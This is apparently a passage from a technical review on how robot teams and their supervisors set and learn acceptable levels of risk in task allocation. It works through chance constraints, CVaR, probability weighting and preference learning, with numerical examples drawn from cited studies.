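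The formula gives every drone the same risk, even if some are much less predictable than others. *Risk allocation strategies for distributed chance-constrained task allocation* (Ponda, Johnson and How, 2013) divides the risk using knowledge of each agent's likely scores and reports better results than with earlier rules of thumb. Neither approach protects the robots unless the score includes a penalty for losing them.

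In *Algorithm for Optimal Chance Constrained Linear Assignment* (2017), Yang and Chakraborty connect such limits to economists' measures of risk aversion. They argue that maximising the average payoff makes sense only for a team that repeats the same problem many times. That is too strong, since a risk-neutral supervisor can reasonably use an average to choose a single plan. However, an average does not guarantee anything about a particular mission.

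Suppose one allocation has an average payoff of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and another has an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 20. If the payoffs are normally distributed, the first will exceed 83.6 with 95% probability and the second only 77.1. If the supervisor needs only 80% confidence, the figures become 91.6 and 93.2, and the second allocation is better.

A planner can also reach these choices by maximising μ − λσ², where μ is the average payoff, σ² its variance and λ the strength of the supervisor's aversion to risk. In this example, the first allocation is better if λ is above 1/30 and the second if it is below. Yang and Chakraborty prove that the best allocation under the chance constraint also maximises this quantity for some value of λ, so their algorithm searches over λ to find that allocation. They assume that the planner knows the average and variance of every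 payoff.

Even when the robots' costs depend on one another, a designer who uses an adjustable parameter like λ can calculate the interval over which the best allocation stays the same. In the example above, a supervisor unsure whether her λ is 0.1 or 0.5 does not need to decide, because both values lead to the same allocation. If her estimates ran from 0.02 to 0.05, the allocation would depend on the exact value, and choosing it would deserve more thought.

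### The average of the worst cases

A chance constraint limits how often a bad outcome occurs, but not how bad it is. Suppose a supervisor can choose between a steady plan and a fast one:

| | Steady plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Duration in 95% of cases | 60 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Duration in the other 5% | 100 minutes | 200 minutes |
| Average duration | 62 minutes | 57.5 minutes |
| Average in the worst 10% of cases | 80 minutes | 125 minutes |

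Both plans satisfy a requirement to finish within an hour with 90% probability. The fast plan would satisfy it even if its bad cases lasted a week. The last row of the table shows the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome in a chosen fraction of the worst cases, here the worst tenth. Half of that tenth are bad cases and half are ordinary ones, so the CVaR is 80 minutes for the steady plan (the average of 100 and 60) and 125 minutes for the fast plan (the average of 200 and 50). A supervisor who required a CVaR below 90 minutes would rule out the fast plan.

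The fraction she chooses reflects her attitude to risk. If she considers all cases, CVaR is the ordinary average and the fast plan is better. The plans are equal if she considers the worst 55%, and the steady plan is better by 100 minutes if she considers only the worst 5%.

Fu, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Task Scheduling for Heterogeneous Robot Teams under Capability Uncertainty*, use CVaR to measure how far a team might fall short of what a task requires. They prefer it to variance because variation does no harm when a team has far more capability than it needs. Their planner handled up to 140 robots and 40 tasks in tests based on a capture-the-flag game and robot services during a pandemic. It adds spare capability to make success more likely, which takes more time and energy.

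CVaR is less informative about small numbers of lost robots. In the worst tenth of cases, Plan A loses an average of 1.00 robots and Plan B 1.15, so the plans look similar even though Plan B is more than three times as likely to lose a robot. In the worst third of cases, the averages are 0.30 and 1.05. The supervisor would need to understand how the fraction affects the comparison before choosing one.

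Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a recent CVaR planner in *UMBRELLA*. In their main simulations, twelve robots monitored, filmed and rescued moving animals in a wildlife reserve, and the planner minimised the average completion time in the worst 5% of cases. It reduced the mean completion time by 23% and its variance by 71% compared with planners that assumed each animal would stay where it was last seen. Much of this improvement probably came from predicting the animals' movements rather than from caution.

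The effect of caution is clearer in a comparison with another version, which predicted movement but ignored the uncertainty in its predictions. When both versions made a single plan at the start, the cautious one was slower on average, at 48.0 seconds against 44.8, but had less than half the variance. When they could revise their plans in the same setting, the cautious version was also faster, at 67.6 seconds against 72.5. Caution therefore does not always worsen the average result, although the danger here was delay and not the loss of a robot. Zhao and colleagues also ran the system on four real robots. Their planner evaluated each plan using only 50 simulated outcomes, so its estimate of the worst 5% depended on two or three of them.

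### Limits in words and in bids

Supervisors may find it easier to describe what they want in words than to choose a probability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Informed Adaptive Swarm Mission Planning in Dynamic Adversarial Environments*, use a large language model to turn a supervisor's guidance into constraints for the planner. An optimisation algorithm then revises the plans of only some of the robots, which saves computing time and avoids unnecessary changes. Wang and colleagues report that in simulated missions with risk zones the planner did not know about beforehand, the robots met more deadlines and kept more closely to safety requirements, while still completing most of their tasks.

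Translating words into constraints can introduce new mistakes. If a supervisor says that the robots should "probably all come back", the model might set a joint limit of 0.60, which allows Plan B, or 0.90, which Plan A only just meets. It might also apply the limit to each robot separately. The supervisor would need to see the resulting constraint, and preferably the plans it rules out, before the robots leave. Otherwise she loses the main advantage of a numerical limit, which is that people can examine it.

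In *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing*, Vassiliades (2026) proposes a system in which people, robots and software offer their skills together with estimates of the risk. For a task such as surveying a stairwell within six minutes, a drone's offer might include a 90% chance of success, an 82% chance of finishing on time and a warning about smoke. A central clearinghouse compares the offers and assigns the tasks. It could send the drone first and keep a slower but safer ground robot as a backup.

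The clearinghouse maximises expected value minus λ times a measure of risk, which could be CVaR or the chance of missing a deadline. A higher λ makes the system more cautious. The clearinghouse can also enforce fixed limits, such as a minimum chance of finishing on time. Vassiliades describes how researchers could test the proposal against other ways of allocating tasks, but has not run an experiment.

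The system would compare each participant's predictions with what happened and penalise overconfidence. This could work well in city maintenance, one of the suggested uses, where the same jobs recur often. In a disaster, jobs may be repeated too few times to reveal overconfidence. If a drone predicts an 82% chance of finishing on time but its true chance is 70%, there is still a 38% chance that it will finish at least eight out of ten jobs on time. The clearinghouse could easily fail to detect the drone's overconfidence until long after the emergency.

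### When the probabilities are wrong

The main objection to a risk limit is that it controls only the estimated danger. Suppose a planner sends out six robots and estimates that each has a 0.95 chance of surviving. The estimated chance that they all return is 0.74, which satisfies a required minimum of 0.70. If each robot's true chance is 0.90, the true chance that they all return is only 0.53, so an error of five percentage points for each robot becomes an error of about 20 points for the team.

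Optimisation can make matters worse, because a planner tends to select the tasks whose danger it has underestimated. For example, a robot might have a 0.90 chance of surviving each of 20 equally valuable tasks, with estimates that are wrong by up to 0.05 in either direction. The errors cancel out across all 20 tasks, but if the planner assigns five robots to the five tasks that look safest, their estimated survival probabilities will average about 0.936. The plan will appear to have a 0.72 chance of bringing all five robots back, when the true figure is 0.59.

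A plan can also meet a joint survival limit while carrying a greater risk of losing both robots. If one aftershock would destroy both robots under Plan A, and nothing else threatens them, the chance that both return rises from 90.25% to 95%, but the chance of losing both also rises, from 0.25% to 5%. A limit on CVaR, here the average number of robots lost in the worst 5% of cases, could reveal the problem because CVaR rises from 1.05 to 2, but only if the planner's model includes the aftershock.

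One reply is to guard against optimistic estimates by assuming that conditions are worse than the best estimate. The planner could use a survival probability of 0.90 for the six robots and refuse to send them all. But Ponda and colleagues find that planning for the worst case is usually too conservative, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy has to be balanced against its cost. Excessive caution can also harm the people awaiting rescue, because if the true survival probability was 0.95 after all, the robots that stayed behind might have found someone.

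The other reply is to adjust the plan during the mission as estimates prove wrong. Garces, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts*, developed a planner that relies less on its forecasts when recent ones have been wrong, and replans tasks that robots have not yet started. In a case study with nursing requests from a Boston hospital, it served nearly every request and reduced waiting times, especially the longest, compared with simpler planners. However, a hospital produces a steady stream of requests to check forecasts against. In a dangerous mission, the evidence that a planner has overestimated survival is the loss of robots, and a supervisor may be unable to reach the others in time to change their orders.

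Signs of trouble that appear before a failure would be more useful. Rossano, Lim and How (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Robot Task Allocation With Strongly Coupled Inter-Robot Rewards*, simulated disaster-relief missions in which a search robot might need another robot to clear debris. When the search robot is slower than expected, the planner raises its estimate of the chance that the robot will need help, and can then give the debris robot useful work nearby before the search robot gets stuck. This increased the expected value of the mission by up to 18% compared with reacting only once the need was confirmed. In a separate test with known probabilities, the method gained up to 15% over assigning spare robots in advance.

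These results concern what a task requires, not whether a robot will survive it, although slow progress over rubble could plausibly indicate both that the task requires more and that the robot is in danger. The method's parameters determine how quickly a delay raises the estimate, so they would also affect how strict a limit based on that estimate would be.

If the planner replans and applies a joint limit of 0.70 afresh in each of three rounds, the chance that every robot survives all three could be as low as 0.34. To keep the limit at 0.70 for the whole mission, the planner must subtract the danger of each round from the budget. After a first round as risky as Plan A, 0.254 of the original 0.357 remains, so the rest of the mission must have at least a 0.776 chance of bringing every robot back.

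Once a robot is lost, no plan can satisfy a requirement that all of them return, so the planner needs a new limit for the remaining robots. Jorgensen and colleagues proposed, as future work, a version of their method that would replan after a loss without exposing those robots to more risk. Keeping their risk the same may still be the wrong choice. A supervisor with fewer robots might want to protect them more carefully, or she might accept more danger to finish the search. Unless she specified before the mission what should happen after a loss, the planner has to wait for her decision or follow a rule that someone else chose.

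## The view that the software should learn the supervisor's attitude from choices

To set a risk limit, the supervisor has to express her judgement as a number before the mission starts. She may find it easier to look at a proposed allocation and suggest a different one. Shi and Sukhatme want the software to learn from such suggestions. It would make the smallest change to its risk parameters that would make its algorithm produce the allocation she suggested, and then plan later tasks with the new parameters.

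Supporters of this view argue that supervisors are seldom experts in optimisation and may not know which parameter to change, and that nobody wants to stop the robots while someone redesigns the planning problem. The supervisor's allocation may be better than the algorithm's because she understands the situation better, or it may just reflect her preferences. They argue that the software should change its parameters only slightly, because the existing values are based on expertise and past data, which a few suggestions should not override. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Multi-Robot Information Gathering with Inverse Submodular Maximization*, make a similar case for robots that collect scientific data, and add that people's preferences tend to change in small steps.

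The method is a form of inverse optimisation, which reverses ordinary planning by starting with an allocation and finding parameters that would lead to it.

### Weighted probabilities

A supervisor who reads that a robot has a 0.70 chance of surviving may not treat it as 0.70 when she chooses. A probability weighting function turns the stated probability p into the weight w(p) that she gives it. Shi and Sukhatme use one devised by the economist Drazen Prelec:

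w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α)

If α and β are both 1, w(p) equals p and the supervisor takes probabilities at face value. A lower β raises every weight, as if she were more confident that robots would survive. A lower α narrows the gap between safe and dangerous tasks. With α at 0.49, a task with a survival probability of 0.70 uses only 2.6 times as much of the danger budget as one with 0.95, down from about seven times at face value. The planner applies the joint survival limit δ to the weighted probabilities, so the budget becomes:

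Σ β(−ln p)^α ≤ −ln δ, summed over the chosen pairings.

In an illustration with ten robots and four targets, Shi and Sukhatme started from face value and a limit of 0.80, then fitted the parameters to two invented suggestions. A bold allocation gave an α of 0.49, a β of 0.36 and a limit of 0.75. A cautious one gave an α of 0.75 and left β at 1 and the limit at 0.80. The robots' chances of escaping damage from the most dangerous target ranged from 0.41 to 0.94, but the reward for capturing it varied by less than 1%, so the choice of robot mainly affected the risk of damage.

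The same parameters give these results for Plans A and B in the damaged building:

| | Face value | Bold parameters | Cautious parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a 0.95 chance | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Weight of a 0.70 chance | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Plan A, both robots return | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Plan B, both robots return | 0.665 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Does Plan B meet a limit of 0.70? | No | Yes | No |

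Plan B passes under the bold parameters only because the limit here is 0.70. It would narrowly fail the 0.75 limit that Shi and Sukhatme fitted with those parameters.

The bold parameters favour risk only on dangerous tasks. They give any survival probability above about 0.87 a weight below its face value, which is why Plan A looks worse under them. The effect is considerable in a larger team. At face value, a limit of 0.70 allows six robots to take tasks with a survival probability of 0.95, but the bold parameters allow only four. After a supervisor makes one bold suggestion about a collapsed building, the planner could hold robots back from safe buildings even if she didn't intend it, because the effect comes from the shape of Prelec's curve.

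### From a suggestion to new parameters

Shi and Sukhatme's planner uses a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step without reconsidering earlier ones. It scores every pairing of a robot with a task by its reward per unit of weighted danger, r / (β(−ln p)^α). It selects the pairing with the highest score, removes that robot and task from consideration, and repeats. It stops when the next pairing would exceed the danger budget.

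With the same rewards as before (5 points for each half of the intact wing and 11 for the collapsed wing), the face-value scores are 97 and 31, so the planner chooses Plan A. With the bold parameters, the scores are 60 and 51. Plan B now meets the limit, but the planner still chooses Plan A because the greedy rule never ranks the collapsed wing first. To reproduce a suggestion of Plan B, the software has to change the parameters further.

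It works out how far from a list of inequalities. At each step, the pairing the supervisor suggested must score at least as high as every alternative still available. Both sides contain β, which cancels, and taking logarithms leaves a simple bound on α. For Plan B:

11 / 0.357^α ≥ 5 / 0.051^α, so α must be no higher than about 0.407.

Another inequality keeps the whole allocation within the danger budget. Among the parameters that satisfy all the inequalities, the software picks those with the smallest weighted sum of changes. In their example, Shi and Sukhatme weighted changes in α and β by 1 and changes in the limit by 20. If the software starts from face value and a limit of 0.70, the smallest weighted change that produces Plan B lowers α to just under 0.407 and β to about 0.37, and leaves the limit unchanged.

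Because the change is as small as possible, the new parameters only just reproduce the suggestion. If the next collapsed wing has a survival probability of 0.69 instead of 0.70, the planner returns to Plan A and the supervisor must correct it again. This caution is reasonable after a single suggestion, which could have been a mistake, but the software may need several corrections to learn something the supervisor thought she had already made clear.

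Finding the smallest change is harder than checking it, because the budget inequality is not convex and a simple search can stop at a solution that is not the best. Shi and Sukhatme use a method called branch and bound. The software divides the possible values of β and δ into four boxes and calculates the least change that any solution in each box could require. It discards any box that contains no solution or whose least change is larger than that of a solution already found. It then splits each remaining box into four and repeats. Each round of splitting halves the largest possible error.

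The supervisor also does not tell the software the order in which a greedy algorithm would have chosen her pairings, and eight pairings can be ordered in 40,320 ways. A second branch-and-bound search builds the order one pairing at a time and abandons any partial order that already requires more change than the best complete order found so far.

### Tests with generated suggestions

Shi and Sukhatme tested the method on randomly generated problems with eight robots and eight targets. No people took part, so the researchers used random allocations in place of human suggestions. They compared the software's answers with those from a brute-force search through a grid of parameter values. At a search depth of eight levels, the software's changes were close to the smallest possible. The brute-force search took five to ten minutes. Branch and bound needed less than a megabyte of memory, and its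 running time rose only mildly with more robots or greater depth.

These tests show that the software can solve the mathematical problem quickly enough to use during a mission, but not that it learns a supervisor's attitude, because a random allocation reflects no attitude. A better test would generate suggestions from a set of parameters hidden from the software, then check whether its later allocations matched the ones those parameters would produce. A test with people could then measure whether supervisors made fewer corrections as the mission went on.

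Shi and Sukhatme used only suggestions that some set of parameters could reproduce, and left the others to future work. Many of the suggestions this excludes are sensible. Suppose a supervisor hears tapping from a room that the software rates as both less valuable and more dangerous than the room next door. No positive value of α will make a greedy algorithm choose the first room, so the inverse problem has no solution. The software therefore can't learn from her suggestion, although this is the kind of case where her knowledge is most useful.

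The method also has trouble learning from a supervisor who shows caution by holding a robot back. If she sends one robot into the intact wing and leaves the other at the base, the inequalities require her one pairing to score highest and fit the budget. The original parameters already meet both conditions, so the software does not change them. The greedy algorithm would then send the second robot too, because no inequality in the published list makes it stop. This problem does not arise when every robot has a task, as when eight robots are assigned to eight targets.

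### What a choice cannot reveal

Even a suggestion that the software can reproduce may have several explanations. Because β cancels from the ranking, it affects the allocation only through the danger budget, where dividing both sides by β gives:

Σ (−ln p)^α ≤ (−ln δ) / β

For a given α, the allocations depend only on the ratio of −ln δ to β, so a β of 0.5 with a limit δ of 0.70 produces exactly the same allocations as a β of 1 with a limit of 0.49. In the first case the supervisor underrates the danger but insists on a fairly safe plan. In the second she does not underrate it in this way but accepts a much riskier plan. Further suggestions would not distinguish the two cases, because the planner behaves identically in both.

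The software must still choose one of them, and the weights on the changes determine which. In the example above, where changes in the limit had a weight of 20, the software explained Plan B by lowering β to 0.37. If all three weights were 1, it would leave β at 1 and lower the limit from 0.70 to about 0.38. The supervisor suggested the same plan in both cases, but with equal weights the record would describe her as willing to accept a much greater risk of losing a robot. Whoever set the weights made that decision, probably without thinking of it as a judgement about her.

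This ambiguity does no harm while the software only assigns tasks, but it matters if someone wants to interpret the parameters. An agency could not rely on the fitted value of β to train supervisors out of misjudging danger, or on the fitted limit to review how much risk they accept.

More suggestions can narrow the range of α, as long as the rewards and survival probabilities are right. If the supervisor sends a robot into a collapsed wing worth 11 points but keeps it out of an equally dangerous one worth 8, α must lie between about 0.24 and 0.41. But if her estimates differ from the software's, the fitted α may be a poor measure of her attitude.

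She might know, for example, that engineers have shored up the collapsed wing, and put the robot's chance of surviving there at 0.90. With that estimate, the greedy algorithm would choose Plan B taking the probabilities at face value, and the chance that both robots return would be 0.855. The software, still using 0.70, would infer that she gives danger less weight. At the next building, where nobody has shored up anything, it could send a robot into a wing where the robot has a 30% chance of being lost.

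The value she places on the robots can mislead the software in the opposite direction. Suppose it has adopted the new α and then she loses her only spare robot. She now counts each further loss as 10 points, which reduces the net value of the collapsed wing from 11 to 8 and of each half of the intact wing from 5 to 4.5. The collapsed wing no longer justifies its danger, even with her lower α, so she suggests Plan A. The software still uses the old rewards, so it would record a change in her view of danger.

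Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a supervisor may disagree with the robots because of a design oversight, new information or a change in her preferences. In all three cases, their method for scientific missions changes the weights on the mission's objectives but not its description of the environment. An interface could reduce the confusion by asking one question after each suggestion, such as "Is this place safer than we thought, more important, or worth a greater risk?" The software could then correct the survival probability, the reward or the risk parameters accordingly. Answering would take the supervisor a few seconds, although people do not always know why they prefer a plan.

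### Regret and requests for help

Researchers at Clemson University have tried to measure supervisors' attitudes to risk before a mission and give them to the robots. They use regret theory, which the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982. According to the theory, a person choosing between two options imagines how each might turn out and anticipates the regret of having picked the wrong one. Large regrets affect the choice disproportionately.

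Suppose a robot can accept its own reading of a camera image or ask a person to check it. The penalty is 30 points for a mistake and 1.5 for asking. To minimise its average penalty, the robot should ask if its chance of being wrong is above 5%. To minimise average regret, where regret grows with the square of the difference between the two results, it should ask if that chance is above 0.3%, because losing 1.5 points needlessly causes very little regret compared with losing 28.5 that it could have saved. The effect reverses when the penalty for asking is large. If that penalty is 20 points, the thresholds are 67% for average penalty and 80% for regret, so a robot that minimises regret accepts a greater risk of error before asking.

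In *A Human-Computer Interface Design for Quantitative Measure of Regret Theory*, Jiang and Wang (2018) measured how strongly people respond in this way. They surveyed 14 engineering graduate students for about an hour and a half each and excluded two as outliers. The students chose whether to have an object picked up by a robot that might drop it or by a reliable but more expensive person. The software adjusted the robot's chance of success until a student liked both options equally, then used those points to fit a regret function and a probability weighting function for each student. Jiang and Wang report that the fitted models predicted the students' choices about as well as the students' own earlier answers to the same problems did.

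Jiang and Wang (2019), in *Respect Your Emotion*, put one of those students' parameters into a simulated search team of one person and ten robots. The robots searched 1,000 cells, of which 100 contained an object, and each robot decided whether to accept its own reading or join a queue for the person's help. Help became more expensive further back in the queue. The results depended heavily on the quality of the sensors and the cost of help:

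| | Regret model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensors 70% accurate, help costs 1.5 points per place in the queue** | | |
| Objects found | 100% | 66% |
| Requests the person handled | 970 | 349 |
| Duration in steps | 385 | 168 |
| **Sensors 50% accurate, help costs 10 points per place in the queue** | | |
| Objects found | 15% | 19% |
| Requests the person handled | 44 | 134 |
| Duration in steps | 58 | 72 |

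With the better sensors, the robots using the regret model found every object by asking for help at almost every cell. The robots that minimised the average penalty missed 34 objects, which added 1,020 points. The robots using the regret model avoided this with 621 extra requests, which added more than 932 points because many of those robots were not first in the queue. By the simulation's own scoring, the regret model probably did worse. If finding every object was worth the effort, the designers should have set the penalty for missing one above 30 points.

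With the poorer sensors, which were no better than chance, the regretful robots asked for less help and found fewer objects. Jiang and Wang consider this sensible because the person is tired and more help would bring only a small improvement. A manager might agree, but the person on duty at a rescue site might not, especially if the objects were casualties.

*Risk-aware Decision-making in Human-multi-robot Collaborative Search* (Jiang and Wang, 2022), a later version, deals mainly with the order in which the person should answer the robots' requests. Ten requests can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, but Jiang and Wang prove that, under their extended regret model, finding the best order reduces to a sorting problem that standard software solves quickly. They report that risk-aware ordering did better than ordering by expected value in simulations using data from three people in an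 earlier study. None of the three supervised a robot team in the test, so it could not show whether they would have accepted the decisions the robots made on their behalf.

In these searches, the robots risk a wrong reading but not destruction. Economists also dispute whether most people's choices fit regret theory. The Clemson group has since explored other models. In *Decision Field Theory for Human-Multi-robot Collaboration*, Mbagna Nanko (2025) uses a theory in which preferences fluctuate over time, particularly under stress, and fits the theory's parameters with machine learning.

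### Comparisons between pairs of plans

Another way to learn from choices is to show someone two plans, ask which is better, and repeat with a new pair. Each answer rules out some descriptions of what the person wants. Wilde, Sadeghi and Smith (2021), in *Learning Submodular Objectives for Team Environmental Monitoring*, applied this method to two robots visiting 17 protected areas along a coast. The robots lacked the battery power to visit every area as often as a scientist might like, and scientists disagree about which areas matter most.

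The planner describes each pair of routes by numbers, such as how often the robots visit each area, and gives each number an unknown weight. If the user prefers one plan to another, the weights must give the preferred plan at least as high a total score. The planner keeps that plan and looks for another that would score much higher under some weights that still fit the user's answers. If the user prefers the new plan, the planner keeps it instead, and if not, it rules out those weights.

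In 200 trials with eight types of simulated user, the robots' routes earned 82% of the best achievable reward after two questions and 95% after 20. Choosing the new plans at random gave 68% after 20 questions. The simulated users sometimes gave the wrong answer, preferring the better plan in 84% of randomly chosen pairs. In a second simulation, with four robots and 20 areas, the method reached 89% after 20 questions.

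Shi and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly used such comparisons for tasks that a robot will repeat many times. Their own method avoids a series of questions because tasks in the field will not recur so often. But a supervisor could answer the questions before the mission, and 20 questions at half a minute each would take ten minutes. Researchers could also use the comparisons to separate her attitude to risk from her values and beliefs, which they cannot do from a single suggestion during the mission.

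Researchers could first ask the supervisor a question that involves no chance, such as how many points of reward would make up for the certain loss of a robot. If her answer is 20, they could show her Plan A and Plan B and vary the stated probability of surviving the collapsed wing. A risk-neutral supervisor would like the plans equally at 0.65, where both average 8 points. If she wanted at least 0.80 before choosing Plan B, she would be risk-averse. The method relies on her accepting the stated probabilities, so researchers would have to tell her to treat them as correct for the exercise.

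Wilde and colleagues did not include danger in their plans. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes it for a single robot moving among pedestrians, where collisions are rare but serious. The researchers simulated each of the robot's possible actions 50 times, then had artificial users compare the resulting spreads of outcomes. Some users judged an action by its average result. Others followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people give rare events too much weight and feel losses more strongly than gains. For the more extreme of these users, a 1% chance of a collision would carry a weight of about 12%.

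Software that assumed everyone judged by averages made worse choices for the users who did not. Tung and colleagues explain that it mistakes an exaggerated fear of rare collisions for a stronger dislike of collisions in general. Software that fitted values and risk weights together did better for those users, but it learned less efficiently when users did judge by averages, because it had more parameters to estimate. The researchers call these results preliminary and have not yet tested the software with people. The comparison also favoured the more complex software, because the artificial users followed the theory it assumed.

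Studies with people have used simpler situations. In *CRED* (2026), participants made six comparisons for each tabletop or navigation task, and physical robots then acted on the learned preferences. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (2020), a robot used cumulative prospect theory to predict which cups a person would reach for while they built a tower together. The participants (ten, judging from the reported statistics) finished faster with this robot than with one that did not model their attitude to risk. These experiments suggest that people can make such comparisons and that a model of their attitude can help a robot work with them. A supervisor who may lose several robots in a collapsed building faces a harder choice, under more time pressure.

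A questionnaire would be quicker than a series of comparisons. For *PATH* (2026), researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology asked 15 people who drove a robot remotely over rough ground five questions about their control of the robot and their preference for speed or safety. The researchers used the answers to sort the drivers into three groups, each with its own risk parameters. But an operator who reports good control may be a good driver, for whom the same slope is less dangerous. The software would then treat her belief about danger as an appetite for risk.

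## The view that the task, not the supervisor, should set the level of risk

Learning a supervisor's attitude to risk is useful only if the robots should act on it, and there are two reasons to doubt that they should. First, her weighting of probabilities may be a mistake. If each robot has a 0.70 chance of surviving a search of a collapsed wing, about three in ten will not return, even if she chooses as though the chance were 0.80. Software that copies her weighting repeats the mistake with every robot it sends out. Second, the right amount of risk depends on what the task needs, which can change several times a day while her attitude stays the same.

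In *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures*, Rudolph, Chernova and Ravichandar object to planners that require the user to fix a tolerance for risk beforehand, such as the λ in μ − λσ² or the fraction of worst cases in CVaR, because the planner then applies the same level of caution in every situation. They base their alternative on research on foraging. Animals tend to choose a reliable source of food if it meets their energy needs and a less predictable one if it doesn't, because they would starve on a steady supply of too little food.

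### Choosing the team most likely to succeed

The planner in *Desperate Times Call for Desperate Measures* divides robots of several types into teams, one for each task. Every task has minimum requirements, such as a certain lifting strength, and a team that falls short fails completely. The planner models the robots' uncertain capabilities as normal distributions and looks for the allocation most likely to meet the requirements.

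Suppose a steady team can lift 9 units on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and a variable team can lift 8 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. Their chances of success depend on the load:

| Units the task needs | Steady team | Variable team |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

A planner that maximised μ − λσ² would score the steady team at 9 − λ and the variable team at 8 − 16λ. It would choose the steady team at any positive λ, even for a task that needs 10 units, where the steady team is half as likely to succeed as the variable team.

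Rudolph and colleagues say that their planner takes the riskier option when no team can meet the requirement on average. This is exactly true only when the teams have equal averages. In this example, the planner would switch to the riskier team at 9.33 units, so it would still send the steady team to a task that needs 9.2, even though both teams fall short on average.

When there are several tasks, the planner maximises the lowest chance of success among them. Rudolph and colleagues chose this rule because maximising the average or the sum could concentrate the robots on some tasks and leave too few for the rest.

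### What the simulations tested

Rudolph and colleagues first generated 100 random problems, each with three tasks and three types of robot. They compared their risk-adaptive planner with random allocation, a risk-neutral planner that tried to meet the requirements on average, and a risk-averse planner that also penalised variance. Their planner generally gave the tasks better and more even chances of success, but took about 3.0 seconds per problem, against 0.4 for the others. They scored all the planners on the probability of success, which only theirs was designed to maximise, and they acknowledge that its lead was to be expected.

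They then simulated an emergency in which clearing debris required 11 units of strength and putting out a fire required 14 units of water. Six robots averaged 2 units of strength and 1 of water, and nine averaged the reverse. Over 10,000 random instances, the risk-adaptive allocation completed both tasks much more often than the others. The published allocations imply these chances if each robot's capabilities vary independently:

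| | Risk-adaptive | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength for the debris (11 needed) | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Average water for the fire (14 needed) | 16 | 13 | 14 |
| Chance of clearing the debris | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chance of putting out the fire | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Chance of doing both | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The planner's formula assumes that robots of the same type are either all strong or all weak. Under that assumption, the risk-adaptive plan's chance of completing both tasks would fall to 0.43, still well above the other plans' chances.

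The risk-adaptive planner gained this advantage without seeking risk. It put the robots where they were strongest and so exceeded both requirements by 2 units on average. The other planners got no credit for exceeding a requirement. The risk-averse plan provides exactly enough on average, so it fails at each task half the time. Although allocations without a shortfall exist, the risk-neutral plan leaves the fire one unit short, probably because the software rounded fractions of robots to whole ones. The scenario is good evidence for leaving a safety margin. Testing the more surprising claim, that a team should sometimes gamble, would require tasks beyond the team's average capability. Some of the 100 random problems may have included such tasks, but the published results combine all 100.

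### Bold and cautious robots in one team

If tasks call for different amounts of risk, a team might do well to include both bold and cautious members. *Impact of Heterogeneity and Risk Aversion on Task Allocation in Multi-Agent Teams* (Wu, Ghadami and colleagues, 2021) describes tests of such teams in a simulated disaster, with agents that varied in capability and aversion to risk. Each agent chose its own tasks from incomplete information, using a policy learned through reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). The paper reports that a well-designed mixed team outperformed a comparable uniform team and adapted better to uncertain conditions.

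This result covers mixed skills as well as mixed attitudes, so it does not show that mixing attitudes helps on its own. The measured gain also depends on which uniform team is used for comparison. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) measures the gain from diversity against the best possible uniform team, which is a harder standard than a single uniform counterpart.

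The researchers, not supervisors, chose how much risk the agents would tolerate. *Optimal Distribution of Tasks in Human-Autonomy Teams*, the Automotive Research Center's plan for the project behind the study, schedules work with models of human decisions first and with real people only in the third year. In the Automotive Research Center's *A Perfect Pairing* (2021), the project's leader, Bogdan Epureanu, describes adding "noise" to the model to represent people's hunches, but noise is different from a taste for risk. In reading notes, the pseudonymous blogger LemonSoda (2025) describes the study's risk-aversion parameter as part of a "noisy rational" model, in which a low value seems to make choices more random. If that second-hand account is right, an agent would choose a certain gain and a gamble with the same average gain equally often at any setting, and we would learn more from the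 study about randomness than about attitudes to risk.

A later paper from the group, *Task Allocation with Load Management in Multi-Agent Teams* (Wu, Ghadami and colleagues, 2022), shows more clearly how designers can build an attitude to risk into an agent. Its agents calculate their own rewards from their beliefs about the disaster, and an adjustable threshold sets how confident an agent must be that a task is finished before it counts the reward. At a threshold of 0.6, an agent could reward itself for putting out a fire that has a 40% chance of still burning, whereas a threshold of 0.95 would require much stronger evidence.

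In the 2022 experiments, all five agents used the same reward function, and the researchers varied the reward for idling and the penalty for moving between two burning sites. With no penalty or a moderate one, rewarding agents for idling raised their unused capability from about 2.5% to 71% without slowing the team. With a high penalty, the team took longer to finish. Each trial lasted 30 steps and the agents also idled after finishing their work, so part of the increase in unused capability came after the emergency was over. Wu and colleagues regard constant activity as a source of risk, so by setting these rewards they also decided how much danger the agents would face.

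Differences in attitude to risk within a team can also cause problems. *Optimizing Risk-averse Human-AI Hybrid Teams* (2024) found that teams in a simulated maze performed at or near the best possible level when the manager and agents were similarly averse to risk. Very cautious agents took long detours around dangerous places even when the manager was less cautious.

### Six conditions for assessing risk

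Calling a supervisor's weighting of probabilities a mistake requires a standard to judge it by. Majumdar and Pavone (2017) propose one in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* They imagine a government agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit enough money to cover accidents, delays and repairs. The size of the deposit is the agency's measure of the robot's risk, and they argue that any sensible measure must satisfy six axioms.

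A supervisor who follows Prelec's function can break some of them. Which ones she breaks depends on the probabilities she applies it to. In cumulative prospect theory, she weights the chance that the cost will reach or exceed each level. In the original version of the theory, she weights each outcome's probability separately. *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion* (2026) calls this difference fundamental. The table assumes that α is below 1 and that she does not distort the costs themselves.

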